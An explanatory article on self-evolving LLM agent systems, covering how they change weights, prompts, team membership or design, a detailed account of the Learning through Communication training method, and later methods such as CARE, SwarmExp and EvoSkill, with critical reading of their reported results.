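# Self-Evolving LLM Agents and the Generation of New Agents During a Task

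## How a system of language-model agents can change itself

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and on its context, the text it is currently working from. An LLM agent runs an LLM in a loop, with instructions and usually some tools, such as a search engine. On each pass the model writes either an action or a final answer. If it writes an action, the surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

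Most agents rely on chain-of-thought prompting and the ReAct loop. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), this substantially improves results on complex tasks without changing the model's weights. The ReAct loop alternates written reasoning with actions, so the model can revise its plan after each tool result.

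An agent also has some form of memory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the current task's context and disappears when the task ends, from long-term memory, which persists for the agent to search later.

A team is a set of agents working on one task. Its members often run the same model and differ only in their role prompts, the texts that make a general model act as a particular specialist.

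### One task and its log

The question "In which year did the university that gave Albert Einstein his doctorate open?" needs two web lookups, because nobody can search for the year before knowing the university. A programmer might write a team of two agents for such questions, a planner and a researcher. The planner's role prompt contains instructions to split a question into lookups, pass them to the researcher one at a time and give the final answer. The researcher's role prompt contains instructions to search the web and report in one line. The stored record of a run is called a log, or in some papers a trajectory or trace. An invented run of this team could produce the following log.

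| Line | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | The Einstein question |
| 2 | Message to researcher | Find the university that gave Einstein his doctorate |
| 3 | Researcher's reasoning | A short biography will list his degrees |
| 4 | Researcher's action | Web search: Einstein degrees |
| 5 | Tool result | Diploma, Zurich Polytechnic (now ETH Zurich); doctorate, University of Zurich |
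| 6 | Message to planner | Zurich Polytechnic |
| 7 | Message to researcher | Find the year the Polytechnic opened |
| 8 | Researcher's action | Web search: Zurich Polytechnic opening year |
| 9 | Tool result | Teaching began in 1855 |
| 10 | Message to planner | 1855 |
| 11 | Final answer | 1855 |
| 12 | Reward | 0 (correct answer: 1833) |

The run goes wrong at line 6, where the researcher reports only the diploma although the search result contains both degrees. The planner's later steps are all sensible given that report. A person reading the log sees the mistake at once, but the reward is a single zero for the whole run. Working out how much each agent or step contributed to a shared result is called credit assignment, and it gets much harder when the log has thousands of lines.

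Storing the log in a file does not change the agents. If the team gets the same question again, it will have the same weights and prompts and may well make the same mistake.

### Four things that can change

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give a compact notation for the ways out. They write an agent system as

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

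where $\Gamma$ is the architecture (which agent acts when, and who sends what to whom) and each agent $i$ has a model $\psi_i$, a context $C_i$ made up of its prompt and memory, and a set of tools $W_i$. A self-evolving strategy is then a function $f$ that takes the current system, a trajectory $\tau$ and feedback $r$, and returns a modified system:

$$f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$$

The aim is to choose $f$ to maximize the system's total score over a sequence of tasks. Methods differ mainly in which part of $\Pi$ they change. In the Einstein team, a method could change the weights, the text, the membership or the design.

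A developer can change a model's weights through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, such as runs that ended in a correct answer, and makes similar outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts that are scored, and training raises the probability of behaviour that earned a high score. Both methods normally affect every later task, and both need many logs because a single failed question gives very little information about how to adjust billions of weights. Learning through Communication, a 2023 method, trained a model on agents' conversations.

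Changing the text takes much less computation than changing the weights. For example, a person or another model can add a sentence to the researcher's instructions telling it to check that the degree in the source matches the degree in the question. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses the word "nonparametric" for agents that learn by revising the material around the model while its weights stay frozen. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) compares storing experience as text with training it into the weights. Stored experience is quick to add or revise, which suits tasks that keep changing, but the paper concludes that neither method is enough alone and that the right one depends on the kind of task and the stage of learning. Qi and colleagues point out that a better prompt cannot take an agent past the limits of its context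 window and its underlying model. Gao and colleagues treat new tools as a separate category, but a tool reaches an agent as code plus a written description, so it behaves much like added text.

A system can change its membership by adding an agent, such as a fact-checker that compares each of a researcher agent's reports with its source. A model can write the new agent's role prompt, so programmers don't have to foresee the need for that agent. AutoAgents generates a team of experts for each task before the work begins, and AgentVerse can also change the team during the work.

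The design is the arrangement of the whole system. The Einstein team could pass search results straight to the planner, or it could run three researchers in parallel and keep their most common answer, which is called majority voting. Voting helps when the researchers make different errors. If three copies of one model all confuse the diploma with the doctorate, they will all answer 1855, and the vote won't correct the error. Design search automates such choices by building candidate systems, scoring them and modifying the better ones. According to *EvoMAS* (2026), most automated design happens once, before execution, and the system then keeps the same workflow throughout the task.

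### Which changes outlast the task

Agents created during a task usually disappear when it ends, while lessons from logs stay. A model can invent the fact-checker just by reading the question, without any log, and the benefit comes in the current run. The sentence about degrees was added only because an earlier run failed, so it can help only later runs.

The builder still decides how long a change lasts, and this decision is separate from the choice of what to change. Qi and colleagues label methods "ephemeral" or "persistent", and examples of both exist for all four targets. The table's examples come from their labels, except for the test-time training method, which comes from Gao and colleagues, and the persistent teams, which come from *EvoTeam* (2026).

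| What changes | Lasts beyond the task | Ends with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | CoMAS: reinforcement learning on rewards from agents' discussions | Test-Time Self-Improvement: a small update on one synthetic example, then a reset |
| Text | AgentCourt: a memory of cases and experience from simulated trials | NegotiationGym: prompts refined between rounds of negotiation |
| Membership | EvoTeam: a library of reusable teams | AutoAgents: a team written for one task |
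| Design | MASS: prompts and communication structure optimised in advance | SelfOrg: agents rebuild their communication network every round |

EvoTeam shows how the two mechanisms combine. For each new query, a model checks whether a stored team can collaborate in the way the task requires and has agents in the necessary roles. The system reuses a suitable team or creates a new one, and a "Chairman" agent then recruits only the members the task needs from that team's roster. Afterwards, other agents read the execution traces and revise the team, the rules by which its members interact, and the skills of individual agents. Other teams can then use those skills. Under such a scheme, the Einstein team's fact-checker would be created during a task and could then become a permanent member.

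An agent's changes to itself can persist without continuing to help it, so *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* separately scores how much agents gain within a block of similar tasks and how much the updates interfere with other tasks.

### From hand-written roles to adaptive teams

The early multi-agent systems of 2023 did not change themselves. In CAMEL, as described in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), a human assigns roles to two agents, an optional third agent makes the task more specific, and the pair then converses, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. MetaGPT encoded a software company's standard operating procedures and passed work along an assembly line of fixed roles. Both systems produced logs, and CAMEL's developers partly intended it as a source of conversations to study, but the roles stayed as people had written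 them.

*Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of how a system of agents can change itself, lists three mechanisms: memory, self-evolution and dynamic generation. People sometimes cite it for only the last two. With memory, agents store past interactions and retrieve the useful ones. With self-evolution, agents alter their goals or planning strategies, or train themselves on feedback or "communication logs", as in Learning through Communication. With dynamic generation, the system "can generate new agents on-the-fly during its operation", as in AutoAgents and AgentVerse. The conference version renames the first mechanism "Memory Retrieval" and keeps the other two.

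Memory and self-evolution are hard to distinguish. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes self-evolution as going beyond reliance on historical records, yet its examples, Learning through Communication and a system called ProAgent, both work from logs of earlier communication. There is a clearer distinction between learning from logs, which includes both memory and self-evolution, and creating agents. Guo and colleagues also criticised memory and self-evolution, as practised then, for adjusting each agent in isolation and ignoring what a team might gain from adjusting its members together. Later work took up this criticism.

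By 2025 there was enough work on self-evolving agents for dedicated surveys. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent*, still surveyed agents in general, covering evolution alongside construction and collaboration. Gao and colleagues devoted a whole survey to what evolves, when and how. What evolves is the model, context, tools and architecture in the notation above. They distinguish adaptation during a task from adaptation between tasks, and they group the methods into three families: learning from rewards, which can be numbers or written criticism; learning by imitation, often of the agent's own successful runs; and population methods, which keep many variants of an agent and select among them. Majority voting can also provide a reward, because agreement among several outputs can stand in for correctness when no answer key exists.

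Fang and colleagues describe a loop in which a system receives inputs, acts in an environment and gets feedback, and an optimiser then modifies the system before the next round. They define an optimiser by its search space, meaning the configurations it may try, and by the algorithm that explores that space. Under this definition, a prompt editor and a reinforcement-learning run are both optimisers. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that whole systems should be able to validate an update and roll it back.

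The surveys disagree about whether generating agents during a task counts as self-evolution. Gao and colleagues' working definition requires updates that come from experience, have a persistent effect and involve some self-initiated exploration or learning. Read strictly, it excludes a team of agents created for one task and then discarded, although they don't enforce a hard threshold and allow for early forms they call "proto-evolution". Qi and colleagues classify AutoAgents as self-evolution and mark it ephemeral. The strict reading is more useful because learning from past runs is a different kind of change from adapting only to the current task.

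### Telling whether a change helped

A higher score after a change is weak evidence that the change helped, and two comparisons make it stronger. A single-agent baseline gives one agent the same task, ideally with the same model and budget as the team. This baseline would likely be strong on the Einstein question, because a single agent would have had both degrees in its context when it chose the second search, with no handover where the doctorate could be lost. An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much the score drops.

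*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the ablation matters. The researchers let agents accumulate written skills or memories over a series of simulated trading tasks and tested them on unseen ones. They compared each method with an agent that never updated anything, then retested the method with its learned material switched off. A method called SkillBoost beat the non-evolving agent by 1.597 points on tasks similar to its training tasks. Over the unseen tasks it lost 1.238 points without its learned skills, so the skills did contribute to its performance. SkillOpt also beat the non-evolving agent on similar tasks, by 0.763 points, but it scored 0.032 points higher with its learned skills switched off, which leaves little reason to credit the skills for the gain.

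## Training an agent on its communication logs

Learning through Communication (LTC) adapts an agent by changing its weights. *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to combine two kinds of feedback, the text that accumulates during a run and the score at the end. For example, a board game with several players produces a lot of conversation and then a win or a loss. Earlier methods fine-tuned a model on the conversation and used the result only to discard lost games. LTC also trains on the lost games, as examples of what to avoid. Guo and colleagues summarise LTC as a way to build fine-tuning datasets from logs, which leaves out this use of failures.

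### The training cycle

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. It struggled to follow task instructions or produce sensible actions, so they first fine-tuned it on successful runs by GPT-3 or GPT-4, two much stronger models from OpenAI. LTC then alternates between two phases.

1. In the exploration phase, the agent attempts a batch of training tasks, and the program stores each run in a buffer. The batch was 256 tasks for a household game, 512 for maths problems and 1,024 for question answering.
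2. In the updating phase, the program draws a sample of recent runs from the buffer and adjusts the model's weights on them.

The next exploration phase uses the new weights, so the buffer keeps filling with runs by the current version of the agent. These runs are useful because the agent's own mistakes lead it into situations that rarely occur in a stronger model's successful runs. In the Einstein example, a researcher agent trained only on perfect runs would have no examples of what happens after it reports the wrong degree. Its own logs would contain such examples, each with a bad score.

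### How the buffer records a conversation

LTC stores every run in the same format, whatever the task:

$$S = (T, M, R)$$

$T$ is the text of the run, split into tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). $M$, the mask, labels each token with its source: 0 for the system (task descriptions, tool results and other feedback), 1 for the agent in training, and 2 for any other agent. $R$ gives each token a reward of −1, 0 or 1. Almost all are 0, because a nonzero reward appears only when the task ends or the run exceeds the buffer's length limit.

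In the invented four-line dialogue below, GPT-4 advises the agent being trained. For simplicity, each word counts as one token and punctuation is left out.

| Line | Source | Tokens | Mask | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Which university awarded Einstein's doctorate | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | GPT-4 | Ignore the diploma | 2 2 2 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | Agent in training | Answer University of Zurich | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
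| 4 | System | Correct | 0 | 1 |

Joining the lines gives three sequences of 13 entries each. $T$ runs from "Which" to "Correct", and the other two are

$$M = (0,0,0,0,0,\;2,2,2,\;1,1,1,1,\;0)$$

$$R = (0,0,0,0,0,\;0,0,0,\;0,0,0,0,\;1)$$

If the agent had answered "Zurich Polytechnic", the last reward would be −1. Either way, the reward is attached to a token that the system wrote, so the training step has to pass it back to the tokens in line 3 that led to it.

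For each token, the working buffer also stores the log of the probability the model gave it and the model's prediction at that point of how the run will turn out. The program leaves out output it can't use, such as nonsense strings and actions it can't parse.

### The loss

Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss smaller. LTC's loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LTC}(S) = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{LM}(T) + \mathcal{L}_{reinforce}(S)$$

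$\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary language-model loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the text in the log. $\mathcal{L}_{reinforce}$ falls as the model gives higher probability to tokens that led to a reward and lower probability to tokens that led to a failure. The constant $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two losses.

For the reinforcement part, LTC uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. Here, the state is the context so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The simplest policy-gradient method raises the probability of every action in a run that ended well and lowers that of every action in a run that ended badly. PPO refines this method in two ways.

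LTC compares each result with a forecast from the value head, a small layer added to the model that outputs a number between −1 and 1. The advantage, written $\hat{A}$, is roughly how much better the result was than the forecast. A correct answer has an advantage close to zero and barely changes the weights if the agent nearly always gets the question right, but has a large advantage if the agent usually gets it wrong. Because the value head makes a forecast at every token, the advantage can also spread a single final reward over the tokens that came before it.

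The other refinement limits how far the policy can move on one batch of logs. PPO computes the ratio $r$ between the new model's probability for a token and the old model's probability for the same token, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{policy} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[m \cdot \min\left(r\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right]$$

Here $m$ is 1 for tokens that count as actions and 0 for the rest. Suppose the old model gave "Zurich" a probability of 0.20, the advantage is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.24 makes the ratio 1.2 and the term inside the brackets 0.6. Raising it to 0.40 makes the ratio 2 and the unclipped term 1.0, but the clipped term stays at 0.6, and PPO uses the smaller of the two. Going past 0.24 therefore brings no further benefit in that update, which limits how much a few lucky or unlucky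 runs can change the model.

The other two terms in $\mathcal{L}_{reinforce}$ are a value loss, which makes the forecasts more accurate, and a small entropy term, which keeps the model from settling too early on one way of acting.

### Which tokens count as actions

Wang and colleagues write that they keep only the agent's own tokens as actions. The agent did not choose the words of a search result, so a reward is not evidence that those words were a good or bad choice. Updating on these tokens would also teach the model to write search results itself when it should run the search.

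Later experiments measured how much this masking matters. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models with PPO to use a search engine, with and without a mask on the retrieved text. A 7-billion-weight model averaged 0.431 on seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 0.343 without it, where 1 means that every answer matches the reference exactly. The same comparison in *ZeroSearch* (2025), on a 3-billion-weight model, showed a smaller effect, with scores of 36.07% with the mask and 34.53% without it.

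LTC's treatment of tokens from other agents (mask 2) is less clear. The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper excludes them from the policy update, while the appendix includes them in the policy loss and excludes them only from the value loss. Under the appendix's rule, the success in the worked example would raise the probability of "Ignore the diploma" as if the agent had written it. The agent would then be learning partly by imitating GPT-4, not just by reinforcement learning. The rule also departs from PPO's assumption that the old model sampled the tokens used in the ratio $r$.

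The language term has a similar problem. In the main text it covers the whole trajectory, so the model also learns to predict other agents' replies and the system's feedback, while in the appendix it covers only the agent's own output from runs with a positive reward. The appendix also moves $\beta$ from the language term to the reinforcement terms, which is harmless because $\beta$ only sets a relative weight.

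### Three ways of producing logs

In the monologue pattern, a single agent runs a ReAct loop until the environment returns a reward or the steps run out. Wang and colleagues use it for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In their sample log, the agent has to put an egg in a bowl. It reasons that the egg is probably in the fridge, takes it out, finds a bowl on the countertop and earns a reward of +1. Just after picking up the egg, it wrongly writes that it has taken an apple. Because the run still succeeds, the model would learn to reproduce that sentence along with the good ones under the appendix's version of the language term.

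In the multi-agent dialogue pattern, agents speak or act in a fixed order and the environment scores the joint result. Wang and colleagues use this pattern for HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from at least two Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 plays a "thinker" that analyses the situation and makes suggestions, and the Llama agent plays an "actor" that makes decisions. They train the Llama agent on both sides of the conversation so that it can play both roles during testing, when GPT-4 is absent.

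LTC also uses the dialogue pattern for Chameleon, a bluffing game. All the players but one know a secret word, and they give clues that show they know it without giving it away. The remaining player, the chameleon, tries to blend in and guess the word. During training, copies of one Llama2-7B model play every role. LTC updates a single model even when several agents talk, whereas later methods train the members of a team jointly.

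The teacher–student pattern adds scoring by another agent. Wang and colleagues use it for GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems. The Llama agent answers a problem, and GPT-4 marks the answer right or wrong and writes a better one. GPT-4 then invents a similar problem, so that the student has to apply the method again and can't rely on memorising the solution. The student's second answer earns its own reward. In the pseudocode, GPT-4's improved answer always receives +1, with the comment "assume teacher is correct", so any mistake in that answer would enter the buffer as a rewarded example.

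### Results

The baseline for every test is a Llama model of the same size, fine-tuned on examples but not trained further with LTC. The HotpotQA score is the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly.

| Test | Tuned on examples | LTC, monologue | LTC, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks, average success (%) | 77 | 90 | not tested |
| HotpotQA, 500 questions, exact match (%) | 28.2 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
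| GSM8k, about 1,000 problems, accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Chameleon against GPT-4 players, games won (%) | 21.9 | not tested | 25.0 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 3.6% to 12%, including in the version published at the NAACL language processing conference (Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Communication Feedback*). The gains in the tables range slightly more widely, from 3.1 points on Chameleon to 13 on ALFWorld.

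Most of the ALFWorld gain comes from two of the game's six task types. On tasks that require finding and placing two objects in turn, average success rose from 8% to 67%, and on "Look" tasks it rose from 72% to 96%. Cleaning tasks stayed at 91%, and the other three types improved by 7 points or less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two-object tasks are hard because the agent has to remember where it found or put the first object.

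On HotpotQA, LTC scored 33.2%, beating PaLM-540B, a Google model about 77 times as large, which scored 27.4% with ReAct prompting. But model size still mattered a great deal. On GSM8k, GPT-3 with chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting reached 78.0%, nearly twice LTC's score.

The ablation compared three training set-ups on ALFWorld only. Training on the instruction data collected in advance brought little improvement. Training on runs the agent gathered itself through the monologue pattern quickly raised the success rate above 80%. Adding the PPO loss, which treats successes and failures differently, made the improvement faster and larger. Fresh logs therefore account for much of the gain, even without reinforcement learning.

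LTC also shortens the prompt, because a trained agent doesn't need worked examples in its context. Compared with prompting methods, it reduced the average input from 836 tokens to 107 on GSM8k, from 1,937 to 167 on HotpotQA and from 1,744 to 189 on ALFWorld. Ordinary fine-tuning can remove the examples too, though.

### How much of the gain is real, and how much is GPT-4

The step from monologue to dialogue on HotpotQA is the most direct evidence that talking to another agent helps. It is worth 2.2 points, which is 11 questions out of 500. At a score of around 32%, the standard error of one result is

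$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 3 points. The difference would have to reach nearly 6 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. If both versions answered the same 500 questions, a paired comparison could detect a smaller gain, but a net gain of 11 would be significant only if the two versions differed on roughly 30 questions or fewer. Two separately trained models probably differ on more than that, so sampling error could easily explain the gain from dialogue.

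The same calculation casts some doubt on the full 5-point gain on HotpotQA and the 3.6-point gain on GSM8k, which both fall a little short of the threshold. The ALFWorld gain, about 17 tasks out of 134, clears it easily. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of games for Chameleon, and a win there depends partly on the other players. The agent won more often in larger games, which they explain by the higher chance that GPT-4 players won the game for it. Still, LTC beat the tuned baseline on all four tests, and again on HotpotQA with a larger 13-billion-weight model (35.8% against 33.8%), which is some evidence for a real effect.

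Stronger models also supplied some of the training data. GPT-3 produced the starting data for ALFWorld and HotpotQA, and GPT-4 produced it for GSM8k, where GPT-3 got too few problems right. The baseline had the same kind of starting data, so that data alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. But in the HotpotQA dialogues and the GSM8k lessons, GPT-4 supplied new text in every round of training, and the baseline got nothing comparable. The extra 2.2 and 1.7 points could come from communication or from the additional GPT-4 output. Wang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by having Llama play both roles during training, or by giving the baseline an equal amount of extra GPT-4 data.

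The monologue results are cleaner because GPT-4 took no part in those training runs, but they are also the only results with no other agent present. LTC's best evidence therefore supports learning from an agent's own attempts, and its evidence for learning from conversation with other agents is weak.

Wang and colleagues offer one observation in favour of training through conversation. GPT-4 sometimes takes "shortcuts" when it generates training data. In one HotpotQA case, it reads the first Wikipedia page and then recalls the second fact from memory instead of searching for it. This works for GPT-4, but a small model that copies the habit would skip searches for facts it doesn't know. The Llama agent trained with GPT-4 in the loop did search for the second page. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent learned something from the interaction that it wouldn't learn from GPT-4's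 logs alone. This explanation is plausible but rests on a single case.

### What became of the approach

LTC's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method scored 90.1% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-weight model, about a fifth the size of LTC's, and 96.1% with a 7-billion-weight one. The comparison is loose because, according to *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), published ALFWorld results differ in their protocols, training budgets and test splits.

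Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on an agent's own logs became common, and researchers showed that this can work without a stronger model's help. Search-R1 trained a model without demonstrations or a teacher, using only a score for whether its final answer matched the reference. The 7-billion-weight version scored 0.433 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.217 for the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also compared PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value head and judges each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same task. GRPO learned faster and had the higher final average in three of their four model settings, but it was less stable than PPO and sometimes collapsed late in training.

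LTC's pairing of a text term with a reward term has also reappeared. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train a personal assistant on its conversations with users. A separate model reads what followed each reply, such as a complaint or a passing test, and votes +1, −1 or 0. If the user's reaction contains a correction, that model also condenses it into a hint. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{RL}\,\mathcal{L}_{GRPO} + w_{OPD}\,\mathcal{L}_{OPD}$$

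with both weights set to 1 by default. The second term, on-policy distillation, trains the model to respond without the hint as it would have responded with it. So the written feedback still shapes the weights, but the model doesn't have to copy another speaker's words.

OpenClaw-RL's tests used simulated users with simple stylistic wishes, such as homework answers without bold text or numbered lists. They measured how many sessions the assistant needed before its first reply met a user's wishes three times in a row. When one model served three users at once, OpenClaw-RL needed 10.3 sessions on average, against 14.5 and 14.9 for two methods that store experience as text. With a separate model for each user, the advantage nearly disappeared (15.0 sessions against 15.1 for both). The users' tasks came from GSM8k, which was used in 2023 to test the agent's ability but here only supplied homework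 problems.

Logs from real use are harder to learn from than logs from a training environment. The agent often fails, and reinforcement learning teaches it little if almost no run succeeds. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Time Training*, repair the logs before training on them, while the user is away. An auxiliary model rewrites a failed run into a corrected one, and the system replays it in the environment to check that it works. The agent then fine-tunes on the corrected runs, with the loss computed only on the assistant's tokens. Next, the auxiliary model finds the earliest faulty step in a new run and replaces only that step, and the agent continues from there. Reinforcement learning then contrasts the original run with the repaired one. Liu and colleagues found that this beat memory methods and ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the gains carried over to workflows the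 agent had not trained on.

Real users also rarely judge more than one attempt at a task, and a score for one attempt doesn't show what a better one would have looked like. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this an "exploration bottleneck" in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*. Their method saves a copy of the starting environment, makes further attempts there when the computer is free, and has the agent score them, using the user's one piece of feedback as a reference. The agent's scores contain errors, so the method helps only when the gains from finding better attempts outweigh the losses from choosing the wrong ones. In experiments with two small models and simulated users, it improved performance more than the alternatives did.

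*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar cycle to live customer support for a food-delivery platform run by the Chinese company Meituan. Like LTC, it began with logs from a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which had been handling the service. An open model with 31 billion weights completed 93.0% of simulated cases after training on these logs, up from 79.0% before. However, inspectors confirmed a serious fault in 6.42% of the trained model's conversations, compared with 5.59% for the untrained model. Copying good logs taught the model the procedures but not how to avoid its own errors.

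After five more rounds of training on its own failures, the agent's fault rate had fallen to 1.97% (11 of 559 simulated cases), against 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction on live traffic went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it, although the final difference is well within what chance could produce. After the first round, the fault rate improved but the satisfaction gap widened to 8 points. The software around the model also changed between versions, so the trend can't be attributed to training alone.

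The results depended heavily on the training method. In the last round, the developers had only 280 repaired failures to learn from. Fine-tuning on the corrected text made the model emit tool calls without stopping. Training it to prefer the corrected step over the faulty one (direct preference optimization, or DPO) made it hand customers to a human in the first turn, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. The method that worked shows a copy of the model the diagnosis and the correction, then trains the original, which sees neither, to match the copy's probabilities. This kept accuracy at 94.1%. Jiang and colleagues think the method is stable because its target is close to what the model already does, whereas training on a few hundred fixed texts can move the weights in any direction.

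The cycle still depends on a stronger, external frontier model, which inspects the conversations, decides whether the agent or another component caused each failure, and writes the corrections. A person approves every release.

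## Turning logs into written experience

A system can also learn from its logs without retraining the model. A model reads the log of a run and writes notes on what worked and what didn't, and the surrounding program adds those notes to an agent's context when a similar task comes up. These notes are written experience, which researchers also call lessons, insights, memories or skills. A skill is usually a longer document that sets out a procedure for one kind of task. A person can read the notes and delete any of them, which isn't possible with weights.

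The process has five steps, and each can fail. The Einstein team's failed run illustrates them.

1. The program saves the log and its reward. The reward may be wrong, especially when a model judges the run because no answer key exists. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites studies in which a judge's errors produced false memories, and in which agents that scored their own runs overrated wrong ones and then reused them.
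2. A model writes a lesson from the log. The useful lesson here is the rule about matching degrees. The model could instead write "Always look for the doctorate", which would have fixed this run but would spoil a question about someone's first degree. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that free-form lessons often help on similar tasks but do harm outside their proper scope, and that broad lessons do more harm than specific ones.
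3. The program stores the lesson. Many systems have a model merge it into an existing document, and each merge can lose or distort detail.
4. When a new task arrives, the program retrieves the lessons that seem relevant, usually by comparing the new task's text with that of old tasks. The match can be superficial. According to *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents that rely on stored runs can generalise worse when the runs are missing or poorly matched.
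5. The agent works with the lesson in its context. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills also fail when agents follow them too rigidly.

A failed run doesn't show that the skill caused the failure, so *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) argues for comparing runs with and without the skill.

### SwarmExp: lessons for an orchestrator

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, creates other agents (sub-agents) for the parts and combines their results. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced SwarmExp, which gives written experience only to the orchestrator. They tested it on four of the eight task types in their benchmark, with 50 examples of each. In this set-up the orchestrator can't use tools or answer by itself. It has to assign each sub-agent a role and a model from a pool of six.

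SwarmExp starts by running the system without lessons and saving the logs. A model then extracts three kinds of experience:

- Skills are workflows. The model groups runs by how the orchestrator organised the work, then turns a strong run from a group into a document of about 600 words. The document covers when to use the workflow, its steps, an abstract example and common mistakes.
- Tricks are single practical rules, for example about how to assign subtasks or when to check results.
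- Model cards describe how each model in the pool behaved as a sub-agent, including whether its actions were well formed and which subtasks suited it. Without SwarmExp, the orchestrator has only descriptions written from public information.

All three go into the orchestrator's context on the next run. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, the scores changed as follows.

| Task | How it is scored | Without lessons | With SwarmExp | Gain |
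|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about many long documents | Mark from an LLM judge | 48.82 | 49.07 | 0.25 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | Credit for each correct point | 10.00 | 16.42 | 6.42 |
| Writing a long survey article | Average of accuracy, style and length | 48.19 | 54.65 | 6.46 |
| Filling a table from web searches | Overlap with the correct table (F1) | 38.67 | 41.59 | 2.92 |

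Only the software-failure score is close to a count of correct answers. Each of the 50 examples is worth 2 points, so a gain of 6.42 means about three more correct examples, up from roughly five to roughly eight. If the lessons fixed three examples and broke none, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in four. On the document questions, a difference of 0.25 points is a total of 12.5 marks across 50 answers, each scored out of 100, which is practically nothing. The article and web-search scores don't convert into numbers of examples.

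Gao, Jin and colleagues also ran the system without lessons five times on several tasks, using two other orchestrator models. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.6 points. The gain is well above that on survey articles but well below it on document questions. They didn't do repeat runs on the software-failure or web-search tasks.

A larger problem is that the lessons apparently come from the same 50 examples per task used to measure the gains. The researchers collected their logs and measured the gains on SwarmBench, and they describe no split between examples that supplied lessons and examples kept for testing. The gains therefore partly measure how well the system does on tasks it has already attempted. The extraction prompts call for general rules without names, dates or other specifics, so answers are unlikely to leak through directly. But a workflow or a choice of model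 can still fit those 50 examples better than new ones. The gains are best read as an upper estimate of what SwarmExp would add on new examples.

In the transfer test, lessons from GPT-5.4's logs improved four other orchestrator models in 14 of 16 settings, and the two exceptions were small losses for DeepSeek-v3.2. This is good evidence that the lessons aren't specific to GPT-5.4, but the test again used the same examples. On the software-failure task, each of the four models gained between 1.5 and 2 points, which is at most one example.

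The better evidence is a small experiment in which the lessons came from a different task. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the orchestrator, the article score was 40.50 without lessons, 51.44 with lessons from article-writing logs and 49.39 with lessons from the document questions. Most of the gain remained, so advice on organising a long piece of writing seems to carry over between tasks. Web search scored 19.05 without lessons and 23.60 with lessons from its own logs, but between 11.42 and 18.47 with lessons from the other three tasks, which seem to have interfered with searching.

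The ablation removed one kind of experience at a time. Removing the model cards lowered the score by 2.49 points on average, removing the tricks by 1.75 and removing the skills by 1.22. It makes sense that model cards would matter most, because an orchestrator can't work out from the question how a model behaves. But the differences are small enough that a rerun could change the order. On the document questions, every version with one kind removed scored below the version with no lessons, so either having two kinds without the third lowers scores on these questions or the differences are noise.

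### EvoSkill: testing a skill before keeping it

*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) divides its examples into training, validation and test sets, and uses three agents with a frozen model. An executor attempts training examples. A proposer reads the failed runs alongside the correct answers and suggests a new skill or a change to an old one. A skill-builder writes the skill as a folder of instructions and, where useful, scripts. The system maintains a set of the best versions so far, and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on the validation set than the weakest of them. The proposer also sees earlier suggestions and their scores, so it can avoid repeating ideas that failed.

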